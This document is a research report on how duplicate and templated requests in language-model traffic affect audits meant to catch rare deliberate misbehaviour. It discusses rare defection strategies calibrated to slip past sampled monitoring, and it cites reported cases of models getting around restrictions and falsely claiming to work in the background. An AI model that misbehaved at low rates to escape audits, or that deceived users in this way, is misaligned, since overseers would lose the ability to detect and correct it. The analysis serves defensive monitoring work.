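# Repeated requests in AI deployment traffic and the detection of rare deliberate misbehaviour

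## Rare misbehaviour and why repeated requests matter

Suppose an AI service answers a million requests, and its language model misbehaves on one in 10,000, giving about 100 bad answers. If a safety team reads 1,000 answers picked at random, it has roughly a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, and could in good faith conclude that the model does not misbehave.

The numbers above are invented, but real test sets are also far smaller than deployment traffic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour that nobody saw during development to become prominent in deployment because the models are used so much.

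This simple picture assumes that all million requests are different. In practice, some are copies of others, and a copy may or may not give the model another chance to misbehave. This affects how many bad answers the service gives and how much a reviewer learns from reading a thousand of its answers.

### When two requests are the same

A request is everything the model receives before it writes one answer: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), any earlier turns of the conversation, attached material such as files, and the latest user message. Two people who type the same question can therefore send different requests, because one of them has been chatting for an hour and the other has just arrived. Requests can resemble each other in several ways:

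- An exact duplicate matches an earlier request, or a stated part of it, character for character. Two customers open a new chat with the same shop assistant and both type "hello".
- A near-duplicate passes some stated test of similarity without matching exactly. "How do I reset my password?" and "how do i reset my password" are near-duplicates under a test that ignores capitals and punctuation.
- A template is a fixed text that someone, usually a program, sends many times with small parts changed. A retailer's software asks for a German translation of 40,000 product descriptions, with the same instruction each time and a different description after it.
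- A shared prefix is an identical opening stretch. Two lawyers attach the same contract under the same system prompt, and then one asks about termination and the other about liability.

Any figure for repetition depends on which of these someone counted and which part of the request they compared. Identical first messages are at least as common as identical full requests, because requests that match in full also have the same first message.

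### Why the same request can get different answers

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. As Dorman and colleagues set out, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. If the model gives one opening word a probability of 99% and another 1%, about one run in a hundred will start with the second word, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely.

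So it makes sense to ask how often one fixed request leads to a given behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. Many of the queries they tested had an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%, including some that the model refused on most tries.

A few tries are not enough to reveal a probability like that. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) compared estimates from few and many answers to the same prompts. The estimated failure rate started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats, so three or fewer answers per prompt could not establish how reliable a model was. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, reduced failures, but the failure rate was still about 5.5% at temperature zero.

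*PosteriorBench* (2026) is much larger, with 50 million answers from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 prompts from the public chat collection WildChat. The answers are labelled for seven behaviours, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. These behaviours are mild stand-ins for dangerous ones, but with this many answers, researchers can count even a very rare behaviour directly.

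### Deliberate misbehaviour, mistakes and misuse

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify bad answers by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm, for example when a hacker asks for help with an attack on infrastructure. In a mistake, the system causes harm unknowingly, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving a confident answer that it knows to be wrong. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough to include even an instinctive bias from training. Deliberate misbehaviour is a narrower category that includes only actions the model takes on purpose.

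A rare defection strategy is deliberate misbehaviour on a very small share of requests. Unlike a mistake, it has an intended rate, and calibration is how closely the realised rate matches that intended rate. With an intended rate of one in 10,000 and a million independent requests, the expected number of cases is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10. The realised count would fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, because chance evens out over so many separate requests.

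*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* reports that frontier models (the most capable of their time) tested in 2026 could take a requested action at very low target rates. Because the researchers asked for the action, the result shows a capability under instruction, not a disposition to misbehave.

Rare unwanted behaviour of other kinds is well documented, and one in 10,000 is a realistic order of magnitude for its rate. In the April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put attempts to get around restrictions during internal use at fewer than one in 10,000 completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour at fewer than two in a million. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reported a rate below one in 10,000 for unwanted actions, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.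 The same held for Claude Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic also found no long-horizon strategic deception. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can recognise such deception.

Rates in traffic from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, are of the same order. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an AI grader to label GPT-5.4's answers. Per 100,000 answers, the model complied with requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing 11.4 times and falsely told users that it was working in the background 8.3 times. Complying with such requests is misuse, but a false claim about background work could be a mistake or a lie, and the count alone does not show which.

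### The chance of catching a rare behaviour

An audit is the inspection of a finite sample of answers for misbehaviour. Let p be the chance that any one inspected answer is bad, and assume for now that the inspector recognises every bad answer. A single answer is clean with probability 1 − p. If the m answers in the sample are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^m. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

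1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a model misbehaves at a rate of one in 10,000 answers, an audit of 1,000 answers has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one case. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 answers, which contain one case on average, and to 95% with 30,000.

Requests do not all carry the same risk. Jones and colleagues use the general formula, which gives each query its own probability p_i and subtracts the product of all the terms (1 − p_i) from one. They found that the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once can be high even when no single query is likely to produce it.

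The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate p when an audit of m independent answers finds nothing. The probability of a clean audit is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/m. A clean audit of m independent answers therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/m, a result known as the "rule of three".

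The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, for any series of more than 30 patients. For 30,000 clean answers the limit is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, which agrees with the 95% above. The true rate could still be just under that limit, which would mean nearly 100 bad answers in a million requests.

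The required sample grows in proportion to the behaviour's rarity. At a rate of one in a billion, it would take three billion answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses indirect methods to estimate probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion, a range where it treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible.

This arithmetic assumes that the answers are independent, which can be false when requests repeat. Suppose the 30,000 answers in the audit come from only 1,000 distinct requests, each repeated thirty times. If each copy has an independent chance of misbehaviour, the calculation still holds. But if the content of the request determines whether the model misbehaves, so that all thirty copies get a bad answer or none does, the audit has only 1,000 independent samples. With one distinct request in 10,000 affected, the chance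 of catching at least one bad answer drops from 95% to 9.5%.

Sampling a single request many millions of times has a similar limit. Fifty million clean answers to one prompt would put the rate of misbehaviour on that prompt below six in 100 million, but would leave every other prompt unexamined.

Audits of real traffic also treat sampled items as independent draws. Williams and colleagues did so when they examined about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026, partly to learn whether any new type of misbehaviour had appeared. They assumed that their procedure would notice a new type if the sample held at least ten cases of it, and they allowed for up to ten new types within an overall error of 5%. This gave a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000, at which the sample would contain 20 cases on average. The rule of three, which needs only one case of a single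 type, would give a limit of about one in 233,000 for the same sample, so the more cautious requirements raise the threshold nearly sevenfold.

Williams and colleagues do not discuss repeated requests. They drew their sample uniformly at random, so it is reasonable to assume independence when estimating the rate in those two weeks of traffic. The sample does not show whether the rate would be the same in a later two-week period, when other requests are repeated.

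OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, says that the method cannot cover behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that a failure which occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million. The detection formula gives a 9.5% chance of seeing such a failure, the same chance that the safety team in the opening example had when it read 1,000 answers.

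### What kind of evidence there is

Researchers and service operators have measured directly how often requests repeat, both in public chat logs and inside live services. The effect of repetition on rare defection is mostly derived, by assuming a pattern of misbehaviour and calculating what follows from a measured amount of repetition. The mathematics is simple and fairly secure, but the assumed pattern is less certain because there is no observed case of such a strategy here to check it against.

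We found no study that measures both how often requests repeat in a body of traffic and how a deliberate low-rate behaviour plays out across the repeats. In *PosteriorBench* and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the researchers repeated the prompts themselves, so the results concern how much the answers to one prompt vary, not how often a live service would receive that prompt again. Williams and colleagues had real traffic and counts of misbehaviour by category. Counting the duplicates among their 700,000 conversations would have gone some way towards measuring repetition and misbehaviour together, even without a deliberate strategy to look for.

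## Repeated messages in public chat logs

Since 2023, several groups have collected large logs of people talking to language models, and other researchers use these logs to train and test new systems. They usually delete repeated messages first, and some report how many. These reports are the main public record of how often chat messages recur.

The figures below come from Chatbot Arena, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so they show how people used models that have since been replaced.

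### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site removes duplicates from the data it publishes, so that data cannot be used to measure how often visitors send the same prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses records from Cohere, where several of the researchers worked. Cohere had models on the site and received the visitor's prompt whenever the site picked one of them. The researchers started with 567,319 records and dropped empty ones and conversations with more than one turn, which left 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. February had too few to analyse.

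Deduplication removed 20.14% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in March 2025. Singh and colleagues used two tests for duplicates, one of which required identical text. The other compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Two prompts matched if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The paper's text does not link the 20.14% figure to either test.

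Of the December prompts, 7.3% also appeared word for word in January, and 9% counted as repeats under the looser embedding test, so most of the repeated prompts were exact copies.

The log combines prompts sent to eight Cohere models, so two copies of a prompt may have gone to different models. If the site matched two Cohere models against each other, the visitor's prompt entered the log twice. Singh and colleagues report that testing three model variants at once instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. If Cohere models took part in 19.4% of the contests and the site chose opponents at random, about 5% of the log would be second copies created this way. This could explain part of the March peak, since Cohere was testing several variants that month.

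### WildChat

The prompts for *PosteriorBench* came from WildChat, a collection of chat logs from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models if they agreed to share their conversations. The WildChat-1M version covers April 2023 to May 2024, when the site offered GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, wanted to train a model to imitate human users and noticed that many of the conversations were nearly the same. They counted every seven-word sequence in the first messages and read the most frequent ones. Several came from templates, one of which appeared in 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates cut the English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336, a loss of 19.7%. The largest template's count equals 17% of the original English total, so most of the loss may come from one fixed text with small changes.

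Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025) cleaned the same collection for *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* and got very different results. They started with about 990,000 conversations in all languages and kept about 520,000. They used MinHash, a fast way to estimate the Jaccard similarity of two texts. Jaccard similarity is the number of different word sequences (here four words long) that the texts share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If two messages contain 100 different sequences each and share 95, there are 105 in total, and the similarity is 95/105, or about 0.9.

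Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, first removed identical conversations from WildChat-1M, which reduced it from 837,989 conversations to 826,319, a loss of 1.4%. They then kept only the English conversations and deleted every one whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. This deletion reduced the 474,405 English conversations to 301,396, a loss of 36.5%.

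The 1.4% figure is low partly because the rule requires the whole conversation to match, including the model's answers, which can differ even when the user's messages are the same. The rule therefore misses many repeated requests.

WildChat-4.8M is a larger release that continues into 2025. Its public version has 3,199,860 conversations, because the publishers withheld another 1.54 million as toxic. Suh and colleagues applied the same two rules to it:

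- Removing identical conversations left 2,869,082, a loss of 10.3%.
- They then took out everything that was already in WildChat-1M or not in English, which left 1,016,665 conversations. The filter on seven-word sequences reduced these to 247,830, a loss of 75.6%.

The 75.6% includes messages that were not copies, because the filter deletes every conversation containing a common sequence, without keeping one as an example, even when the messages ask for different things. "Write a short blog post about the benefits of yoga" and "Write a short blog post about the benefits of composting" begin with the same seven words. If more than 100 people start a message that way, the filter deletes all of their conversations. The threshold is also a fixed number, so an equally popular phrase is more likely to exceed it in a larger collection.

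Even so, the later part of WildChat-4.8M does seem unusually repetitive. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, describes huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection, which look more like the work of programs than of people. A template for the image generator Midjourney appears 145,547 times, or in 4.55% of the conversations, and the most common template appears about 200,000 times. The study's main analysis therefore excludes everything from September 2024 onwards.

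### LMSYS-Chat-1M

LMSYS, the group that launched Chatbot Arena, published a million conversations from a free online service with about 210,000 users. The conversations date from April to August 2023, and many are with small open models such as Vicuna-13B.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, looked for varied questions to test models' factual accuracy. They began with 516,771 English first messages of at least 32 characters, then removed 12.1% as duplicates and another 30.9% because placeholders had replaced people's names. They also filtered out prompts with a Jaccard similarity above 0.9 because some users had sent thousands of identical prompts.

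It is unclear whether the 12.1% covers only exact copies. The two percentages account for almost the whole drop to the final 294,333 prompts, so either the similarity filter removed fewer than a thousand prompts or the 12.1% already includes near-duplicates. The 12.1% also leaves out very short messages such as "hello", which are probably among the most repeated.

In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) cleaned the same collection much more strictly because they wanted only messages typed by a person. They found the exact message "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times. They removed any first message that appeared more than three times, and any that had the same first or last 25 characters as another. This reduced 777,000 English conversations to 295,000, a loss of 62%. The final number is close to the one in *FactBench* only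 by coincidence, since the two studies had different starting points and rules.

A rule based on 25 characters is very broad. It matches "Can you write me a story about dragons" with "Can you write me a story about divorce". The 62% therefore shows how much the researchers discarded, but it is weak evidence of how often the service received the same request.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

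The measured share of duplicate prompts depends on the matching rule. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares two rules on the same 13,197 prompts from WildChat. When matches had to be identical byte for byte, 5.81% of the prompts were duplicates. With MinHash and a Jaccard threshold of 0.9, the figure was 31.32%, more than five times as high.

The table below puts the main figures side by side. Some of the percentages follow from counts that the studies report.

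| Log and period | Study | Sample | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Nov 2024 to Apr 2025 | Singh and colleagues | 197,217 single-turn conversations | Exact text or embedding similarity | 20.14% removed on average, 26.5% in March |
| Chatbot Arena, Dec 2024 to Jan 2025 | Singh and colleagues | December prompts | Exact text | 7.3% returned in January |
| Chatbot Arena, Dec 2024 to Jan 2025 | Singh and colleagues | December prompts | Embedding similarity above 0.95 | 9% returned in January |
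| WildChat-1M, Apr 2023 to May 2024 | Suh and colleagues | 837,989 conversations | Identical conversation | 1.4% removed |
| WildChat-1M | Naous and colleagues | 478,498 English conversations | Templates found through seven-word sequences | 19.7% removed |
| WildChat-1M | Suh and colleagues | 474,405 English conversations | Any seven-word sequence seen over 100 times | 36.5% removed |
| WildChat | Zhang and colleagues | About 990,000 conversations | MinHash on four-word sequences | About 47% removed |
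| WildChat | *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 13,197 prompts | Exact bytes | 5.81% duplicates |
| WildChat | *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | The same 13,197 prompts | MinHash, Jaccard 0.9 | 31.32% duplicates |
| WildChat-4.8M, 2023 to 2025 | Suh and colleagues | 3,199,860 conversations | Identical conversation | 10.3% removed |
| WildChat-4.8M, without WildChat-1M | Suh and colleagues | 1,016,665 English conversations | Any seven-word sequence seen over 100 times | 75.6% removed |
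| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Apr to Aug 2023 | Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | 516,771 English first messages | Duplicates, possibly including near-duplicates | 12.1% removed |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Schneider and colleagues | 777,000 English conversations | Same message over three times, or same first or last 25 characters | 62% removed |

The rules measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average the last column. Exact matching finds people and programs that send the same text, but misses a copy with one extra space. An embedding can match a question with its paraphrase, or even its translation, though the model may treat the two differently. Matching shared word sequences is good for finding templates, but also picks up common sentence openings.

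Studies also differ in which part of a conversation they compare. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark built partly from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, groups conversations by the first 200 characters of the opening message and ignores openings shorter than 60 characters. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) compares all of a user's messages in a conversation, joined together, and ignores capitals and extra spaces. A conversation that opens with a common question and then moves to something unusual could count as a duplicate under the first method but not the second.

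The percentage of repeated messages also depends on what counts as a repeat. Suppose a log has five messages, of which three are identical and two are unique. Keeping one copy of each message removes two of the five (40%), while deleting every message that occurs more than once removes three (60%). The December figure for Chatbot Arena is instead the share of one month's prompts that also occur in another month.

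The share of repeated messages also depends on the size of the log. If a message makes up one in a million of all requests, the chance that it appears at least twice in a random sample of 197,217 requests is less than 2%, so it would almost never count as a duplicate. In a billion requests, it would appear about 1,000 times, and all but the first would be repeats. A service with much more traffic than these logs will therefore have a higher share of repeated messages, even if its users behave the same way.

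### A matching first message is not a matching request

Most of these studies compare only the first user message, not the whole request. The Chatbot Arena figures come closest to whole requests, because single-turn conversations have no earlier turns. In the other logs, conversations that start with the same message can diverge after the first answer. Even the opening requests can differ, for example if a service puts the current date in its system prompt.

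Long conversations contain a lot of repeated text but few repeated requests. Each time the user writes a new message, the service sends the model the earlier turns again. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measures this in 5,000 WildChat conversations, where removing the repeated text reduced the total volume by about 80%. The median reduction was 22% in conversations of two to four turns and 92% in those of 20 to 49 turns. A service can cache its work on the repeated text and reuse it, but each request ends with a new message, so the requests share a prefix but are not duplicates.

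Counts of shared word sequences also cannot distinguish identical requests from requests that fill in the same template with different details. If a request's content determines whether the model misbehaves, identical text sent 81,196 times is one case, but a template sent that often with a different detail each time is up to 81,196 cases.

### Who sends the same message again

Programs probably cause much of the repetition. Schneider and colleagues assumed that a script had sent any message that appeared more than three times, because they thought a person was unlikely to enter the same prompt many times by hand. That assumption is plausible for a user who sends thousands of identical prompts, but less convincing for short messages. Among 210,000 people, more than three have probably asked for a joke in the same words. Even the message about the single dot could come from many people who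 copied it from the same place.

WildChat-4.8M also contains more direct signs of automated use. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes many first messages that contain a whole earlier conversation, with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". The senders seem to have been working around the website's limits to use it as a free substitute for OpenAI's paid API.

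Researchers also add to the repetition. Singh and colleagues ran a script on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025 to find out which companies were secretly testing models. The script ran about 150 contests a day. In each one, it sent one of two versions of the question "Who are you?", followed by an easy question such as what the capital of England is. They collected 5,864 contests.

People also copy prompts from one another. Suh and colleagues describe the messages their filter removed as formulaic queries that users often copy and paste. The Midjourney template could be an example if people took the instructions from a guide and added their own idea for a picture, but a program could have produced the same pattern. The difference matters for monitoring because a single user who sends a prompt a thousand times could compare the answers, while a thousand people who paste the same prompt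 each see one answer and are unlikely to notice if one of the thousand is bad.

Some users contribute many conversations to these logs. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* excludes every conversation that mentions any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club* to remove the output of one prolific user. These conversations are far from independent samples of what people ask, even if they are not exact duplicates.

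Popular test questions are a likely reason that prompts recur from month to month on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues note that its users lean towards developers, which could lead to too many puzzles, mathematics problems and questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry". People post such questions online, and others try them whenever a new model comes out.

Retries are harder to assess because none of these studies counts them separately. A user who dislikes an answer may send the same message again, and a program may do so automatically after an error. Retries would be especially informative to a monitor because the same request comes back soon, often from the same person.

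### How free access and testing distort the logs

Free access probably makes the logs more repetitive than ordinary paid chat. It attracts people who want to run scripts without paying for each request, and a few of them can produce a large part of the traffic. People also visit Chatbot Arena to compare models, which gives them a reason to ask a standard question repeatedly. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday or rewrite an email has less reason to do that. The 20.14% from Chatbot Arena is therefore likely to be too high for a log of the same size from people typing into a chat window.

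Other features of the logs lower the estimates. The Cohere log contains only the prompts that the site sent to Cohere, so if a visitor's prompt appeared twice on the site, Cohere may have received just one copy. Chatbot Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents and the instructions that may accompany them. Above all, these logs are tiny compared with the traffic of a major service, so they miss most repeats of moderately common messages.

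For a large chat service, the effect of size could easily outweigh the effect of free access, at least for short messages. Greetings, simple factual questions and well-known puzzles would recur many times a day even if no one used a script. Long messages with personal details would still be mostly unique. The logs are even weaker evidence about companies that build a model into their own software, where a program may send the same instructions with every record it processes. Such traffic could have more templates than WildChat but hardly any exact duplicates, if every record is different.

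## Repetition measured inside live services

Companies that run language models have a practical reason to track repetition, because they can avoid redoing computation for repeated text. Prefix caching reuses the computation for opening text that requests share. Semantic caching reuses a whole answer when a new question means much the same as an old one. Research on both gives figures for business traffic and private chats, which the public chat logs don't include.

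### How prefix caching works

Before a language model writes the first word of an answer, it must process the entire request. For each token, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two requests open with the same 5,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, however the requests continue.

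Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, describe how a service takes advantage of this:

1. The service computes the keys and values for a request and groups them into blocks. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, a block covers 16 tokens by default.
2. It keeps the blocks in memory after the model has finished its answer.
3. When another request arrives, the service compares it with the stored blocks, starting from the first token and stopping at the first difference.
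4. It reuses the blocks that match and computes the rest.
5. The model writes a new answer, again picking its tokens at random.

With prefix caching, two identical requests still get separately sampled answers, so caching saves computation without copying misbehaviour from one answer to another.

A cache hit proves that two requests share a prefix, but not that anyone repeated a request. When two lawyers ask different questions about the same long contract, nearly all of the second request can come from the cache. If two customers type the same question into two different shops' AI assistants, the repeated question produces no cache hit because the system prompts differ from the start.

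Hit rates also give long texts more weight, because they are usually calculated from blocks or tokens. A thousand people who type "hello" add very little to the total, while one long contract fills hundreds of blocks.

Prefix-cache hits can still give an upper bound on how many requests are exact duplicates. An exact duplicate matches an earlier request to the end, so it produces a nearly complete hit if the earlier blocks are still in memory. With unlimited memory, the share of exact duplicates therefore can't be higher than the share of requests with nearly complete hits.

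### Consumer and programmatic traffic at Alibaba

Wang and colleagues analysed traffic from one of Alibaba's serving clusters in December 2024 and February 2025. One trace (a record of requests over time) came from consumer products, mostly a chatbot, and the other from businesses whose programs called the model directly. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the text, so they worked with hashes, codes that each stood in for four tokens. Within a trace, the same text always had the same code.

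The published results describe one typical day from each trace. The reuse rates assume a cache with unlimited memory, so they reflect the traffic and not the memory capacity of Alibaba's computers.

| Measure | Consumer traffic | Programmatic traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that continue an earlier conversation | About 46% | 0.08% |
| Blocks that a cache could reuse | 62% | 54% |
| Single-turn requests that another single-turn request could reuse | Under 30% | Over 50% |
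| Time within which 80% of reuse happens | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |

The 62% is the share of blocks that had already occurred in an earlier request after exactly the same preceding text, not the share of requests that were repeats. In consumer traffic, much of the reuse comes from the earlier turns of conversations.

Programmatic traffic has almost no such conversations, and 97% of its cache hits come from single-turn requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how programmers write software. A program that translates documents sends the same built-in instructions as a system prompt with each new document, sometimes more than ten times a second.

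Another result supports this explanation. Caching only the first half of each programmatic request achieved almost all of the possible reuse, so the repeated text is mostly at the beginning and the rest tends to change, as in a template.

However, some conversations labelled single-turn may be parts of longer ones. A program can store a conversation itself and send the full history with every call, and the service might then record each call as a new conversation.

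Reuse was also very uneven, with 10% of the blocks producing 77% of it. In programmatic traffic, 15% of the users sent 90% of the requests. Hits between users were rare, which suggests that most businesses write their own system prompts rather than take them from a shared library. A count of blocks is weak evidence of how often short questions repeat, because many people may type the same one without adding much to the count.

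Fewer than 30% of single-turn consumer requests had an opening that another single-turn request could reuse. Identical requests have identical openings, so 30% is a rough upper limit on the share that exactly repeated another single-turn request that day. The real share is probably much lower, because a common system prompt is enough to make an opening reusable. The "over 50%" figure for programmatic traffic sets no upper limit.

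### A year of requests at Chutes

A newer and much larger trace comes from Chutes, a platform that hosts thousands of models, many of them supplied by its users. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests that about 315,000 users sent between April 2025 and April 2026. The trace gives the length of each request but not the prompt. For the last two months only, it also gives the number of tokens that came from the prefix cache.

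Most requests in those two months reused either almost none of their text or almost all of it. Nixon and colleagues think this pattern arises because a request either continues an earlier conversation, repeating nearly all of its text, or starts a new one.

An exact duplicate and a long template with a short new item at the end would both show almost complete reuse. If a program sends 10,000 tokens of instructions followed by a 50-token customer review, the cache can supply 99.5% of the tokens in every request after the first, even if no two reviews are the same.

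The timing suggests that programs send much of this traffic. About half of the requests arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous request from the same user to the same model, which is too fast for a person to read an answer and type a reply. About 80% arrived within ten seconds. Nearly all requests that followed an earlier one came within 15 minutes of it, so a monitor that compares a request with recent ones from the same user would not have to look back far to find most of the related text.

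Reuse also depended on the user and the task. Most users had little reuse, while a small group had a lot. Many requests to two DeepSeek models, one of them popular for chat and role-playing, reused nothing. Requests to MiniMax-M2.5, which people use heavily for coding and agents, more often reused a medium or large share of their text.

The Chutes figures describe a real cache with limited memory, unlike the Alibaba figures. Each server at Chutes has its own cache, and when the platform is busy it spreads one user's requests over many servers. An exact duplicate can then reach a server that has never processed the original and count as a miss. The share of duplicates at Chutes could therefore exceed the share of requests with nearly complete reuse.

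The trace could still provide a rough estimate. Nixon and colleagues have made it public, so anyone could count the requests that came almost entirely from the cache and match an earlier request's user, model and length. Some of these would be different requests that happen to have the same length, but a low count would suggest that repeats are rare.

### Shared openings in conversations and agent work

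Requests from agents share more of their text than requests from ordinary conversations. In *DualMap*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used two traces from the serving system Mooncake to test a way of assigning requests to servers. The prefix caching ratio, meaning the share of the text that a cache could reuse, was about 40% in the conversation trace and 59% in the trace from agents and other tool-using software.

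Agent requests share more text because each one starts with long instructions and descriptions of the available tools. Two very common openings seem to account for about half of the agent trace. The average agent request was 8,596 tokens long, so the 41% that a cache could not reuse still comes to about 3,500 tokens, or several pages of new text. The Mooncake data also cover only about an hour, according to Nixon and colleagues, so they do not capture requests that recur the next day.

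Long agent sessions are the clearest example of high cache reuse without repeated requests. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and works through 50 steps. After each step, it adds 1,000 tokens, such as its latest action and the result, and sends everything to the model again. The 50 requests contain 1,725,000 tokens in total, but only 59,000 of them are new, so an ideal cache would reuse 96.6% of the text.

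In one production application described in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), agents fetched web pages 4,389 times. About 24% of the distinct addresses were fetched more than once, and these accounted for 64% of the fetches. This works out at roughly 2,100 distinct addresses, of which about 500 were fetched five to six times each on average. A little over half of all fetches therefore went to an address the application had already visited.

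This is repetition in the material agents read. Two agents that open the same page have usually reached it by different routes, so the requests containing it differ. The repeated pages could still matter if a model's misbehaviour depended on a particular document rather than on the whole request.

### Semantic caching and the ChatGPT user study

A semantic cache compares requests by meaning, usually using embeddings. The service finds the stored question most similar to the new one and, if the similarity is above a set threshold, returns the old answer without running the model. This saves more computation than prefix caching, but the answer can be wrong if the two questions are similar but need different answers. It also changes how misbehaviour spreads, because every later user whose question matches gets the same text.

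The measured rate of repetition depends heavily on the threshold. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested a cache on the same 120,000 search queries at different thresholds. The cache answered 8.6% of the queries at a threshold of 0.99, 17.0% at 0.98 and 23.2% at 0.97, so lowering the threshold by 0.02 nearly tripled the apparent repetition.

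No single similarity threshold avoids both false matches and missed matches. At 0.97, the cache gave wrong answers to more than 1% of the queries. That threshold would also fail to match "credit card for very bad credit" with "credit cards for horrible credit", which a human reviewer accepted as the same question, because their similarity is only 0.929.

*MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports a small, early study of this kind of repetition among 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, who had used the service for 332 days on average. Each participant ran a program on their own computer that searched their chat history for similar queries, so the researchers never received the text. Across about 27,000 queries, an average of 31% of a participant's queries closely resembled one of their own earlier ones.

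The study is useful because it covers private conversations over a long period, whereas the Alibaba results describe single days. However, 20 people from a university setting are a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, and the program left out queries longer than 256 tokens, which are probably less repetitive.

The 31% also refers to messages rather than full requests. Someone who writes "make it shorter" in ten different conversations has sent ten similar messages, but the model receives a different text to shorten each time. Gill and colleagues recognise this problem, and their cache compares the earlier conversation as well as the latest message before returning a stored answer.

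### Repeated questions in web search

Search logs offer a useful comparison because people have typed questions into search engines for much longer than into chatbots. Cui and colleagues divided their 120,000 search queries into classes, each containing different wordings of one question. About 30% of the queries were singletons, alone in their class. In classes of 20 or more, 96% of the queries were reusable, meaning that an answer to an earlier query in the class would also have answered them.

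The 96% follows almost directly from the size of the classes. The first query in a class has nothing to reuse, and every later one does. In a class of 25, this makes 24 out of 25 reusable, or 96%. The 30% looks more like a fact about how people search, but it depends on how others prepared the data:

1. Microsoft researchers took a sample of 26 months of logs from the search engine Bing, up to January 2020. As Craswell, Campos and colleagues (2020), in *ORCAS*, explain, they listed each combination of a query and a clicked page once and discarded the number of times it had occurred.
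2. To protect privacy, they kept only queries that a large number of different people had typed. They also required a click on one of 3.2 million selected pages. This left 10.4 million distinct queries.
3. The makers of a caching benchmark later sampled 500,000 of these, grouped similar ones together and kept the largest groups, which contained 150,000 queries. They used a language model to decide which queries needed the same answer.
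4. Cui and colleagues set aside a fifth of the benchmark for choosing settings and replayed the remaining 120,000 queries in random order.

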